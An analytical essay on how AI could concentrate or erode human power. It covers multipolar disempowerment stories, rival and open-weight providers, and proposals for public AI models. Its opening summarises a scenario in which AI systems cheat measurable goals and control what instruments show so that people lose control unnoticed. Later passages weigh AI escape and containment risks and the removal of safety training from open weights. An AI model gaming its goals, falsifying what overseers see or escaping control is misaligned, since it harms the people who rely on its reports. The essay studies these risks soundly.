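*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how people could lose control without any one person or machine setting out to take it. In one of its stories, companies automate their management because automated firms decide faster. These firms gradually trade mostly with one another, and together they can mine, manufacture and build everything they need. Their human directors can no longer follow what the firms do, and any director who slowed a firm down would lose business to the others. The firms gradually use up resources that people need to live.

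Critch emphasises that it hardly matters which firm does what. If one closed, another would take over its part, just as another accounting firm would serve the shops if the first refused to automate. This makes it hard to stop the process by finding a firm to blame, and persuading one company to behave well would not change much.

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* ends similarly. People give AI systems measurable goals, such as profit or safety scores, and add more checks whenever a system finds a way to cheat. The checks soon depend on AI too. Eventually the systems control what the instruments show, so everything looks fine even though people have lost control. Christiano says that in his story AI is harder to align, and society handles it more competently, than he expects.

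Christiano and Critch disagree about the cause. Christiano considers every machine in his story misaligned. He asked Critch why an automated firm that served its shareholders would use its resources against their interests. Critch's answer is competitive pressure. A firm that poisons a river may make its own shareholders richer even if the shareholders of all firms together would prefer clean water. If obedient firms can still ruin people this way, aligning each AI with its owner is not enough, but alignment solves most of the problem if owners would notice and agree to stop.

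### Davidson's objection and the replies

Tom Davidson raises a similar doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people could lose their influence as AI replaces their work, but doubts that everyone would. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can use AI to invest on their behalf. They also decide which films, news and ideas make money, so they keep their influence over culture. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would still have AI to warn them if they were about to lose control.

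Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the disempowerment story need either misaligned AI or power concentrated among a few people, and other researchers already study both. He guesses that a scenario where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either.

Jan Kulveit, who led the original paper, replied that an AI can be aligned with an institution without being aligned with anyone who works there. British tax officials collect revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Similarly, AI systems that serve a ministry could reduce its minister to signing what they produce. If the systems instead obeyed one person, such as a president, that would be a personal dictatorship. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after Parliament's forces defeated him,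 and James II was overthrown.

Kulveit also argued that income from capital is less secure than it looks because it depends on the state, which has to protect property and could confiscate it. Someone who can still work can rebuild lost savings, but someone who lives only on investments has nothing to fall back on. Most people have also had no legal way to buy shares in the leading AI companies while these were private, although Anthropic has since listed on the stock market.

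Another of the paper's authors doubted that powerful people would cooperate to keep control even if they saw the danger. They may not agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Some might also accept their AI taking over in a century if they could be rich and powerful until then, and each person who did would put pressure on the others.

Davidson expects leaders to cooperate partly because few states and companies have leading AI. When he tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds more adapting those companies' models. In this scenario, some customers prefer flattering AI to truthful AI, and the people who warn about the danger become a shrinking minority. He found the scenario more convincing than he expected, though still unlikely. So his objection to gradual disempowerment is strongest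 when there are few providers, but in his work on coups he warns about having too few.

The objection changes the explanation for most people's loss of leverage more than it changes the loss itself. A nurse whose hospital no longer needs her has lost her leverage whether its owners are a dozen billionaires or a network of automated firms. The type of owner does affect what could help her, since people might still tax billionaires or vote against them, but could do neither to a system that no one controls any longer.

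### Two rivals with similar models

Suppose two companies have about equally capable models that reliably obey them. If the head of one tries to seize power, the other can warn the government and help defend it. Each also has the skill and a motive to check the other's models for secret loyalties. A second provider removes much of the danger of a company coup, as long as neither company gets far ahead and they don't plot together. It does less to stop a president who can buy from both. It also doesn't keep workers necessary, because both companies want their customers to automate more.

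A second provider is less useful if the models don't obey. Both companies use similar methods, so a flaw in one model is likely to appear in the other, and a government that turned to the second model for help might encounter the same flaw. Aguirre (2025) goes further in *Keep the Future Human* and argues that superhuman AI would absorb power instead of giving it to its makers. On that view, the companies are competing for control that neither would have, so it wouldn't matter whether there were one project or two.

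### Twenty providers, one without safeguards

Now suppose there are 20 providers, and one drops all its safeguards. That provider is unlikely to seize power, because the other 19 have similar models. The other effects of dropping the safeguards depend on what its model can do.

Suppose one of 20 AI providers takes no precautions. If its model gives bad advice or helps fraudsters, each case harms a limited number of people, and customers and banks can respond. If it helps someone make a dangerous virus, the precautions of the other 19 hardly matter, because a determined person only has to find the one provider that doesn't stop such requests. This is true even if each of the other 19 stops 99 out of 100 of them, which would bring the average across all 20 to about 94.

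The careless provider may also lead others to weaken their safeguards, because of clauses like the one on rivals in OpenAI's framework and because some customers want fewer refusals.

This calculation uses invented numbers to combine the two dangers. Suppose the chance of AI enabling a few people to seize power is 10 per cent with a sole project, 4 per cent with two rivals and 1 per cent with 20. A careful provider has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and the careless one has a 30 per cent chance. All these chances are independent. If nobody can contain a system that escapes, any loss of control is a disaster. If rivals can use their own AI to contain 95 per cent of escapes, only the other 5 per cent are disasters.

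| Providers | Chance of disaster if nobody can contain an escape | Chance if rivals contain 95% of escapes |
|---|---|---|
| One careful provider | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Two careful providers | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Twenty, one of them careless | 42.7% | 3.4% |

Twenty providers are by far the most dangerous choice in the first case and the safest in the second. The result for a sole provider depends on the assumed 10 per cent chance that it enables a seizure. If that chance were only 1 per cent, and adding a rival halved it, one provider would be slightly safer than two when nobody can contain an escape, with a total risk of 2.0 per cent against 2.5. If every AI reliably obeyed its owner, there would be no escapes and 20 providers would have the lowest risk, at 1 per cent, but the careless one could still help a customer make a virus.

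The numbers also depend on providers failing independently. If they all used the same flawed training method, they might all fail together. Adding careful providers would then increase the danger only slightly, but their AI would do little to help contain an escape.

How well other providers can contain the harm from a careless one probably depends on the kind of harm. If the careless provider's model can find flaws in software, the others can use their models to find and fix the same flaws, though many organisations install fixes late. But a new virus could spread for months before anyone had made and distributed a vaccine.

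A government can also close the careless provider without depriving anyone of AI, because its customers have 19 others to choose from. Closing a sole provider would cut off every hospital and bank that relied on it, so a government might hesitate even after a serious accident. But a government cannot close a provider beyond its reach abroad, and closing one that has already published its model for anyone to download would not remove the danger.

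## Do open-weight models give users control that no provider can take back?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can copy them and keep using the model whatever the developer later decides. OpenAI was able to threaten to cut Cursor off in 2026 because Cursor sent its requests to models on OpenAI's own computers. Cursor's in-house programming model did not have that weakness. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) explains that Cursor's maker had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that Moonshot cannot recall a file that someone has already copied.

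### What the weights allow

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main benefits of open-weight models. Users can run a model on their own machines without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it to stay the same, since the developer cannot change or retire it. A bank that has spent months testing a downloaded model has to repeat the tests only when it chooses to replace the model.

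Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means training it a little further on one's own examples. That costs far less than training one from scratch, which almost no user could do. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A thousand chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would need about five and a half months to do that many.

Users would also lack a full account of how the model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required for open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Researchers can study an open-weight model's internal workings as it runs, which a closed provider's customers cannot do, but they can't determine from the weights everything the developer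 trained it to do.

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which worries some American politicians. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren finds this part of the report vague, since any AI system could have hidden faults. He notes that DoorDash, a food delivery company that uses Chinese models, already treats all their output as untrusted.

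### Who can run a large model

A parameter stored in 8 bits takes one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves that, usually with some loss of accuracy. The table applies this to three models. The sizes of the two largest come from Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026).

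| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 744 billion | 744 GB | 372 GB |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves computing but not memory, because it may need any of the others for the next token. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,130 GB of memory. It could hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter but DeepSeek V4 Pro only at 4, while a good laptop could hold Gemma.

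Smaller models are weaker. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below. The leader scored 60 in June. But small models improve quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, those that fit on consumer graphics cards trail the best AI by a year or less.

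If a suitable server costs $20 an hour to rent, running it all month costs about $14,400, while a 20-person firm with median AI spending among Ramp's customers pays about $326 a month. But Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that the American telephone company AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. That would cost more than $30,000 a day at the average price Ramp's customers paid in early September. AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year.

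Users also face obstacles other than money. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 24 per cent named maintenance as a challenge with open models and 23 per cent named deployment, while only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

Most users therefore rent open models from hosting companies, which charge by the token like closed providers. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer whose host raises its prices can move to another without adapting to a new model. If every host dropped the model, a new one could start offering it. Renters still depend on their host to keep their data private and run the model properly. *How far behind are open models* suggests that some hosts may run models in a degraded form. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved American hosts, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese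 AI use*.

### How far behind open models are

In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap in May was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two important releases, have come out since then, so the May estimate may no longer hold.

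The lag seems to be longer in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on short security exercises and on a simulated attack on a company's network. It matched closed models from four months earlier on the exercises and from nearly seven months earlier on the simulated attack. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch's hacking index put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so their results don't show whether the lag grew between the summer and the autumn.

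Open models may also be further behind than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* found a gap almost twice as large on private tests, perhaps because developers can train their models on questions like the public ones.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. A firm whose work needs a score of 50 loses nothing by choosing GLM-5.2, but one that needs 60 can't use it. The gap also varies with the work. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in a comparison of web page programming, while Fable 5 led it by 92 rating points on professional office work. On the usual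 rating scale, the closed model would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons on that office work.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June 2026 only 5.8 per cent of businesses that paid for AI used a model-serving platform, Ramp's best proxy for the use of open or Chinese models. Yet an opinion article in Townhall claims, without giving a source, that open-weight models process more than a third of the tokens businesses use. The claim is unsourced, but several companies that route requests to AI models have published figures at least that high for their own customers.

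| Source of the data | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|
| AI.cc, a reseller of access to AI models | 38% in early 2026 |
| Databricks, a data software company | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% by November |
| Vercel's gateway | 11% in April 2026, 56% in August |
| OpenRouter, requests from the United States | 60% in August 2026 |

The first two rows come from secondary reports, Open Source For You's *Enterprise AI Costs Crash 67%* and Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). The OpenRouter figure comes from Uren.

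Ramp measures the share of firms that use open models, while these companies measure the share of tokens. Suppose 100 firms buy AI. Ninety-four use 10 million tokens each, all from closed models. The other six use 200 million each and get two-thirds of them from open models. If closed tokens cost $2 a million and open ones $0.20, then 6 per cent of the firms use open models, which account for 37 per cent of the tokens and less than 6 per cent of the spending.

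Vercel's data show a similar pattern. In June, open models processed 29 per cent of its tokens, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) says that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used one in production. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that in August open models accounted for 56 per cent of tokens and 14 per cent of spending, so an open token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one on average.

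Neither kind of figure covers the whole economy. Customers of services such as Vercel's and OpenRouter switch models more readily than most businesses, so they probably use open models more too. But these services don't record the use of models that firms run on their own servers, and the House committees warn that such use is hard to track.

### The effect on closed providers' prices

Open models can restrain a closed provider's prices even if few customers use them. Suppose a closed model does work worth £10 to a firm, and an open model does a poorer job worth £8 and costs £1 to run. The firm gains £7 from the open model, so it will pay at most £3 for the closed one. Without the open model, the provider could charge almost £10, so the firm saves about £7 even if it never uses the open model.

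Ramp's figures fit this example, since 96.4 per cent of the firms using model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. But in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall in token prices mostly to rivalry among the big closed providers and calls the smaller open-weight companies marginal. According to Infostart, the Financial Times treated the cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September as signs of a price war with Chinese rivals.

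The price cuts of 2026 fit both explanations. OpenAI's July cut was four times as deep for Luna, its cheapest line, as for Terra. One would expect that pattern if open models were strongest at simple work. In late August, Z.ai priced GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), and in September OpenAI released a new Luna at $0.10. But the same day, OpenAI also halved the price of Sol, its line for harder work, and Anthropic released a cheaper Opus model.

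### What a release makes permanent

A closed provider can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw a model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options for any version whose weights it publishes. The model may still refuse harmful requests because of its training, but people who have the weights can remove that training.

Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Criminals can also use closed models, but the providers can shut down their accounts.

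Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that openness helps defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, and he says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics within a week the way a ransomware gang can.

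The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to strengthen their defences. About five months later, according to the House committees, an American AI developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model was about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed general access to this ability but could not prevent it.

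Developers can do more before they publish. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing hacking material from training data a good but imperfect method.

Publishing the weights also removes limits that protect people other than the user. The call centre that wanted to score every call could run an open model on its own servers, and no provider could detect or stop it. A defence ministry could use an open model for surveillance in the same way. A licence might forbid such uses, but the developer would struggle to enforce it.

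Open weights also make it harder for rival providers to sustain an agreement to slow AI development. Suppose the closed providers agree to stop improving their models for a year, while open developers four months behind continue at the same speed. The open models would catch up after four months, and for the remaining eight the closed providers would lose customers without holding back the most advanced AI. But open developers might slow down too. The House committees say much of the Chinese companies' apparent progress came from training on American models' answers without permission. If so, those companies would have less to copy during a pause. An agreement that included open developers could delay new models, but people could keep adapting those already released.

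### If Chinese developers stop releasing

Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. Some governments also depend on Chinese models. Singapore's flagship model is based on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

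The companies have commercial reasons to publish less. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported in April that Alibaba and Z.ai, which had much less investment to draw on than American companies, had begun to keep some models closed because they needed revenue. The House committees add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

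The Chinese government may also restrict releases. On 16 October it published draft rules that would require an export licence for the core technology of the most powerful models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Four Chinese models had passed the parameter threshold, and none had passed the training threshold.

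China's draft AI export controls don't cover technology that is already public, and the government promises streamlined procedures such as automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. But Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that the rules also wouldn't cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore find it easier to rent a Chinese model, which its owner can switch off, than to get a copy to keep.

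In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so. Chinese companies have since differed on whether to release their weights. By mid-November Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Later that month, People's Daily celebrated Moonshot's release of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

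If releases stopped, users would keep the models they already had. A firm that sorts receipts with GLM-5.2 could do so for years, though it would have to supply newer information itself, such as changes in tax law. Its bargaining position would get worse as closed models improved. If no other developer filled the gap, a four-month lag would become 16 months after a year. In the £10 example, if the closed model improved so that its work was worth £15 to the firm while the open model stayed the same, the most the closed model's provider could charge would rise from £3 to £8.

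American companies also publish open models, but in Epoch's May 2026 data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. That gap was larger than the one between the best open and closed models. Newer American models, such as Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, may have narrowed the 11-point gap. The House committees say the United States still has no open model that competes on both price and performance, and they want the government to help build one.

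According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the two committee chairmen also urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek's technology out of federal civilian agencies' systems. By November the Trump administration had not restricted private companies' use of Chinese models, although officials had discussed making companies disclose it. If Congress adopted the chairmen's proposals, an electricity company that had built its control systems on Qwen might have to replace it, even though Alibaba could not take it back.

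## Could a publicly funded model give people a real alternative?

People can download capable open-weight models only because companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba choose to publish them, and those companies can stop. A government could fund a model and publish it, or run it as a service for anyone who wants it. Supporters call this a public option for AI, meaning a publicly funded service offered alongside private ones.

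### How a public option works

The legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott set out the general theory in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. Public libraries, for example, guarantee everyone something to read, and bookshops stay in business beside them. Schneier on Security's *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* applies the idea to AI, arguing that a public model could guarantee access to everyone, as the postal service does, and set a standard that private services have to beat.

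The standard could cover price or terms. In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, sold electricity partly to show what private utilities ought to charge. The utilities complained that the comparison was unfair because the agency had cheap federal money. Terms are easier to compare. If a public assistant works well without keeping its users' conversations, a private provider will struggle to argue that it has to.

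A public option also gives dissatisfied customers a provider to switch to. Suppose a private assistant is worth £20 a month to a user and costs £10, while a public one is worth £14 and costs £5. She gains £10 a month from the private assistant and would gain £9 from the public one. If the private provider starts selling her conversations to advertisers, and avoiding that is worth more than £1 a month to her, she is better off switching. But if the private assistant improves until it is worth £30 to her at the same price, and the public one stays the same, the provider can impose terms that are up to £11 a month worse for her before she leaves.

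Users of a public service can voice complaints to their elected representatives as well as to the service. But if its most demanding users moved to better private models, the service could decline like Hirschman's state school and would have fewer people to defend its budget.

### Computing power, models and services

Governments can fund AI at several levels, and not all of them give the public an alternative. Public computing power lets researchers and companies train or run models on state-funded machines. A public model is a trained system that others can use. A public service lets an ordinary person open an app and ask a question.

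Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, explain why publishing a model isn't enough. A teacher who wants help with a lesson plan can do little with the model file alone. Someone still has to pay for chips to run the model, train it further for particular uses, keep it available and oversee it, and only a few organisations can currently do this.

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, surveyed public AI programmes in nine jurisdictions. They found that some governments buy from private companies, which is quick but leaves them dependent on their suppliers. Others fund networks of universities, and a few run AI resources themselves.

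### Apertus

The best-known public model is Apertus, built by two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative* (Allen, 2025) reported its launch on 2 September 2025. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, the smaller one needs about 8 GB of memory and fits on a good laptop.

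Apertus is more open than the Chinese models, because its developers published the training data, the code and intermediate versions as well as the weights. According to PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*, they trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and 40 per cent of the text was not in English. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the project's own site, says the developers removed personal information and respected website owners' requests to leave their material out.

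The initiative began in late 2023 with about 20 million francs from the federal universities and more than 10 million hours of chip time on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. At a commercial rate of about $1.50 an hour, the chip time would be worth about $15 million, so the project started with roughly $40 million in funding and computing.

By a common rule of thumb of about six calculations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Apertus's developers did not simply lack computing power. Kimi came out later and uses only part of its network for each token, so it got more from each calculation. Moonshot, unlike the Swiss universities, also had a commercial reason to train its model heavily for programming.

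The developers claim that Apertus matches the best open models of its own size. But Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, who support public models and consider Apertus far ahead on transparency, concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models on benchmarks. (Nathan Sanders, who wrote the article with the security expert Bruce Schneier, is not the senator in its title.)

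Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model accepts images and sound as well as text and can handle about 262,000 tokens at once, four times as many as before. According to IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss hosting company Phoeniqs said this was the first version able to serve as the basis for AI agents. Phoeniqs sells access to the model from Zurich and Basel and is targeting banks and health care, so it has a reason to promote it.

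#### Who uses it

A month before the launch, *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, August 2025) described a landscape of publicly funded models "that are not actually being used". It blamed bureaucracy, a lack of people who know how to develop products, and fear of legal trouble over copyright. Tan, Jackson and colleagues also wanted governments to merge these efforts into a new company, so they had some reason to stress the failures.

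*Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads and some real uses of the model, but also weaknesses on key tasks that limit its competitiveness. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one firm's automated systems may download the same file hundreds of times, while someone else may download it once and never open it. OpenAI, by comparison, claims 1.2 billion users a week.

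The known users of the model wanted to keep their material in-house or to know how the model was made, and didn't need the most capable system. The canton of Ticino uses it in an internal service that translates confidential government documents. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, runs it on its own machines to draft its newsletter and search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. Medical researchers used it as the basis for an open set of medical models. Ticino could have run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers, but it could not have inspected that model's training data.

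Apertus is a public model, but it launched with little public service built around it. Business customers could reach it through Swisscom, the majority state-owned Swiss telecoms company, and people abroad could use a separate non-profit service. PCtipp noted that anyone else who wanted to make practical use of it would need servers and an interface. The project has not promised every resident an assistant, so it does not yet provide the guaranteed baseline described in Sitaraman and Alstott's theory.

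### Programmes in Europe and North America

Most other public money has gone to computing power. The amounts below were announced between 2023 and 2025, and not all of the money has been spent.

| Programme | What it offers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | Open models for European languages | €37.4 million |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Very large data centres | €20 billion fund, with private investors |
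| National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | Computing, data and models for researchers | Mostly company donations; a federal task force put the full version at $2.6 billion over six years |
| Empire AI (New York State) | Computing for universities | More than $400 million, public and private |
| CalCompute (California) | Planned public computing cluster | A 2025 law ordered a plan for it |
| Sovereign AI Compute Strategy (Canada) | Computing for researchers and companies | C$2 billion over five years |

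The American pilot gives the government little independence. Sitaraman and Parek found that companies had donated most of the pilot's resources. Amazon's cloud business supplied computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied access to their models, so a researcher who relies on a donated Claude account still depends on Anthropic.

New York pays for Empire AI but leaves technical decisions to scientists at its universities. The state put the machines at the University at Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful, partly to spread the economic benefits beyond New York City. Canada funds a network of research institutes that train specialists and advise businesses. These programmes may produce useful research and could train the people a public model would need, but they don't give customers who are unhappy with ChatGPT an alternative.

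Several countries also have their own models, including Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Spain's Salamandra, but building separately duplicates much of the work. Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose that countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan instead set up a joint company like Airbus, which European governments created to compete with American aircraft makers. Each country would adapt the shared model to its own languages and run it in its own data centres. They suggest starting with four laboratories and warn against giving each country a fixed share of the work, because politics has damaged other joint European projects.

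### The American proposal of 2026

In the *New York Times* on 31 May 2026, the columnist Ezra Klein called for a publicly controlled model about as good as the best private ones. New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a summary written by Claude, says he also wanted subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and government promises to buy AI solutions to public problems.

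A week later an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, rejected the idea in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that a government AI would be obsolete before it was finished, and pointed to the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website. He also argued that the government would have to compete with the richest companies in history for engineers and chips, and that legislators would fight over which district got the data centre and might insist on union labour or American equipment.

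Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different plan, in which the public would take half the shares of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The shares would bring in money but could weaken regulation. Senator Angus King asks in *Debatable* whether a government would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company it partly owned (Chalfant, 2026). Nathan Sanders and Schneier make the same objection, citing Norway, where they say the state's dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy. They prefer to raise money by taxing AI and to influence the industry through a public model that would compete with the companies instead of sharing in their profits.

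### How good it would have to be, and at what cost

A public model that is well behind the best private ones can still translate a letter or explain a form. It helps less in a dispute with someone who has better AI, such as when a worker appeals a dismissal and the employer's lawyers use a much stronger model.

Open-weight models already provide much of the everyday baseline, and a public service could run them. Tan, Jackson and colleagues think a team of ten could produce a first version in three months, with about $150,000 of computing. Running the service would cost more, but not a great deal by government standards. If ten million people each used 20,000 tokens a day, the bill would be about $50 million a year at the average of $0.68 per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in early September 2026. If each person instead had an agent that used a million tokens a day, it would be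 about $2.5 billion a year.

Such a service would still depend on companies continuing to publish their models. A country that can train its own has some insurance if they stop, even if its model is worse in the meantime.

Matching the leading providers would cost far more. Tan, Jackson and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at $2 billion in August 2025, about 50 times what the Swiss initiative started with. A government that trained one such model a year and employed 1,000 specialists at an average of $1 million would spend $3 billion a year, not counting the cost of running the model for users. That is probably too low an estimate, since Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX alone about $15 billion a year for computing. Canada's C$400 million a year is roughly 2 per cent of that. The United States could afford $15 billion a year, since it already spends about $25 billion a year on NASA,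 so the harder question is whether it could hire the specialists.

### Lockwood's critique and the advocates' answer

Sitaraman and Pascal made the fullest American case for public AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024). They want the government to build public data centres, train models on them and hire many more AI specialists. They argue that a "more affordable mission-driven staff" could build systems for public purposes and would also be better at judging what private companies offer.

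Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks the proposal misunderstands the labour market. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure and previously worked in government supercomputing. He says affordable AI experts don't exist, and that people the government trains will leave once they see what companies pay. He also thinks the plan ignores partnerships that already work, such as the Department of Energy's laboratories, which are run by contractors and buy their supercomputers from private companies. He considers it unrealistic for the state to train models as good as the leading private ones, and too expensive "even by government standards".

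Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated some of these objections. They say a public system would complement private ones and concentrate on work that companies neglect, such as safety research. They see the need to hire many technical staff as an advantage, because they think the government has relied on contractors for too long. They also argue that the government can innovate when it has to, citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

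Those examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody else was hiring people to build atomic bombs or land on the Moon, whereas AI companies are bidding for the same few researchers a public project would need. Operation Warp Speed paid private companies to develop and make vaccines, so it supports Lockwood's case for partnership.

Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold an important product over a political disagreement, and Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so. Anthropic came close in 2026, when it refused to drop two of its limits on military use. But the Department of Defense quickly found other suppliers, which suggests that a government with several suppliers may not need its own model to deal with this danger.

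Lockwood's objections apply mainly to a public model at the frontier. Ten people running an existing open model don't need to be among the world's best researchers, and Switzerland found enough capable staff in its universities.

### Competing on price or on terms

A public option that undercut private providers would speed up automation, as any price cut does. In the earlier example with two private providers, adopters automate 53 units of work at a price of 47. If a public provider sold unlimited access at its cost of 20, the private providers would have to match that price, and adopters would automate 80 units. If it sold at 10, taxpayers would be subsidizing employers to replace people, and adopters would automate 90 units.

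Suppose the public provider instead charges 47, like its rivals, but promises not to keep customers' data. The price doesn't encourage more automation, and the provider makes 27 on each unit it sells. Rivals may have to offer the same promise to keep their customers. Automation might still rise a little, because better terms bring in users who had stayed away. Ticino, for example, might never have sent its confidential documents to an outside company to translate.

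*Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) suggests that such terms can attract customers. Customers may want privacy and an assurance that a foreign government won't cut off their access. Many would rather use a service whose rules come from a government they trust.

The public provider could also give every resident a free daily allowance and charge companies the market price. The bookkeeper who lost her job would get cheap help, but her old employer would have no extra reason to cut more staff. A tax on tokens, which Nathan Sanders and Schneier mention as one way to share the profits of AI, would slow automation slightly by raising the price.

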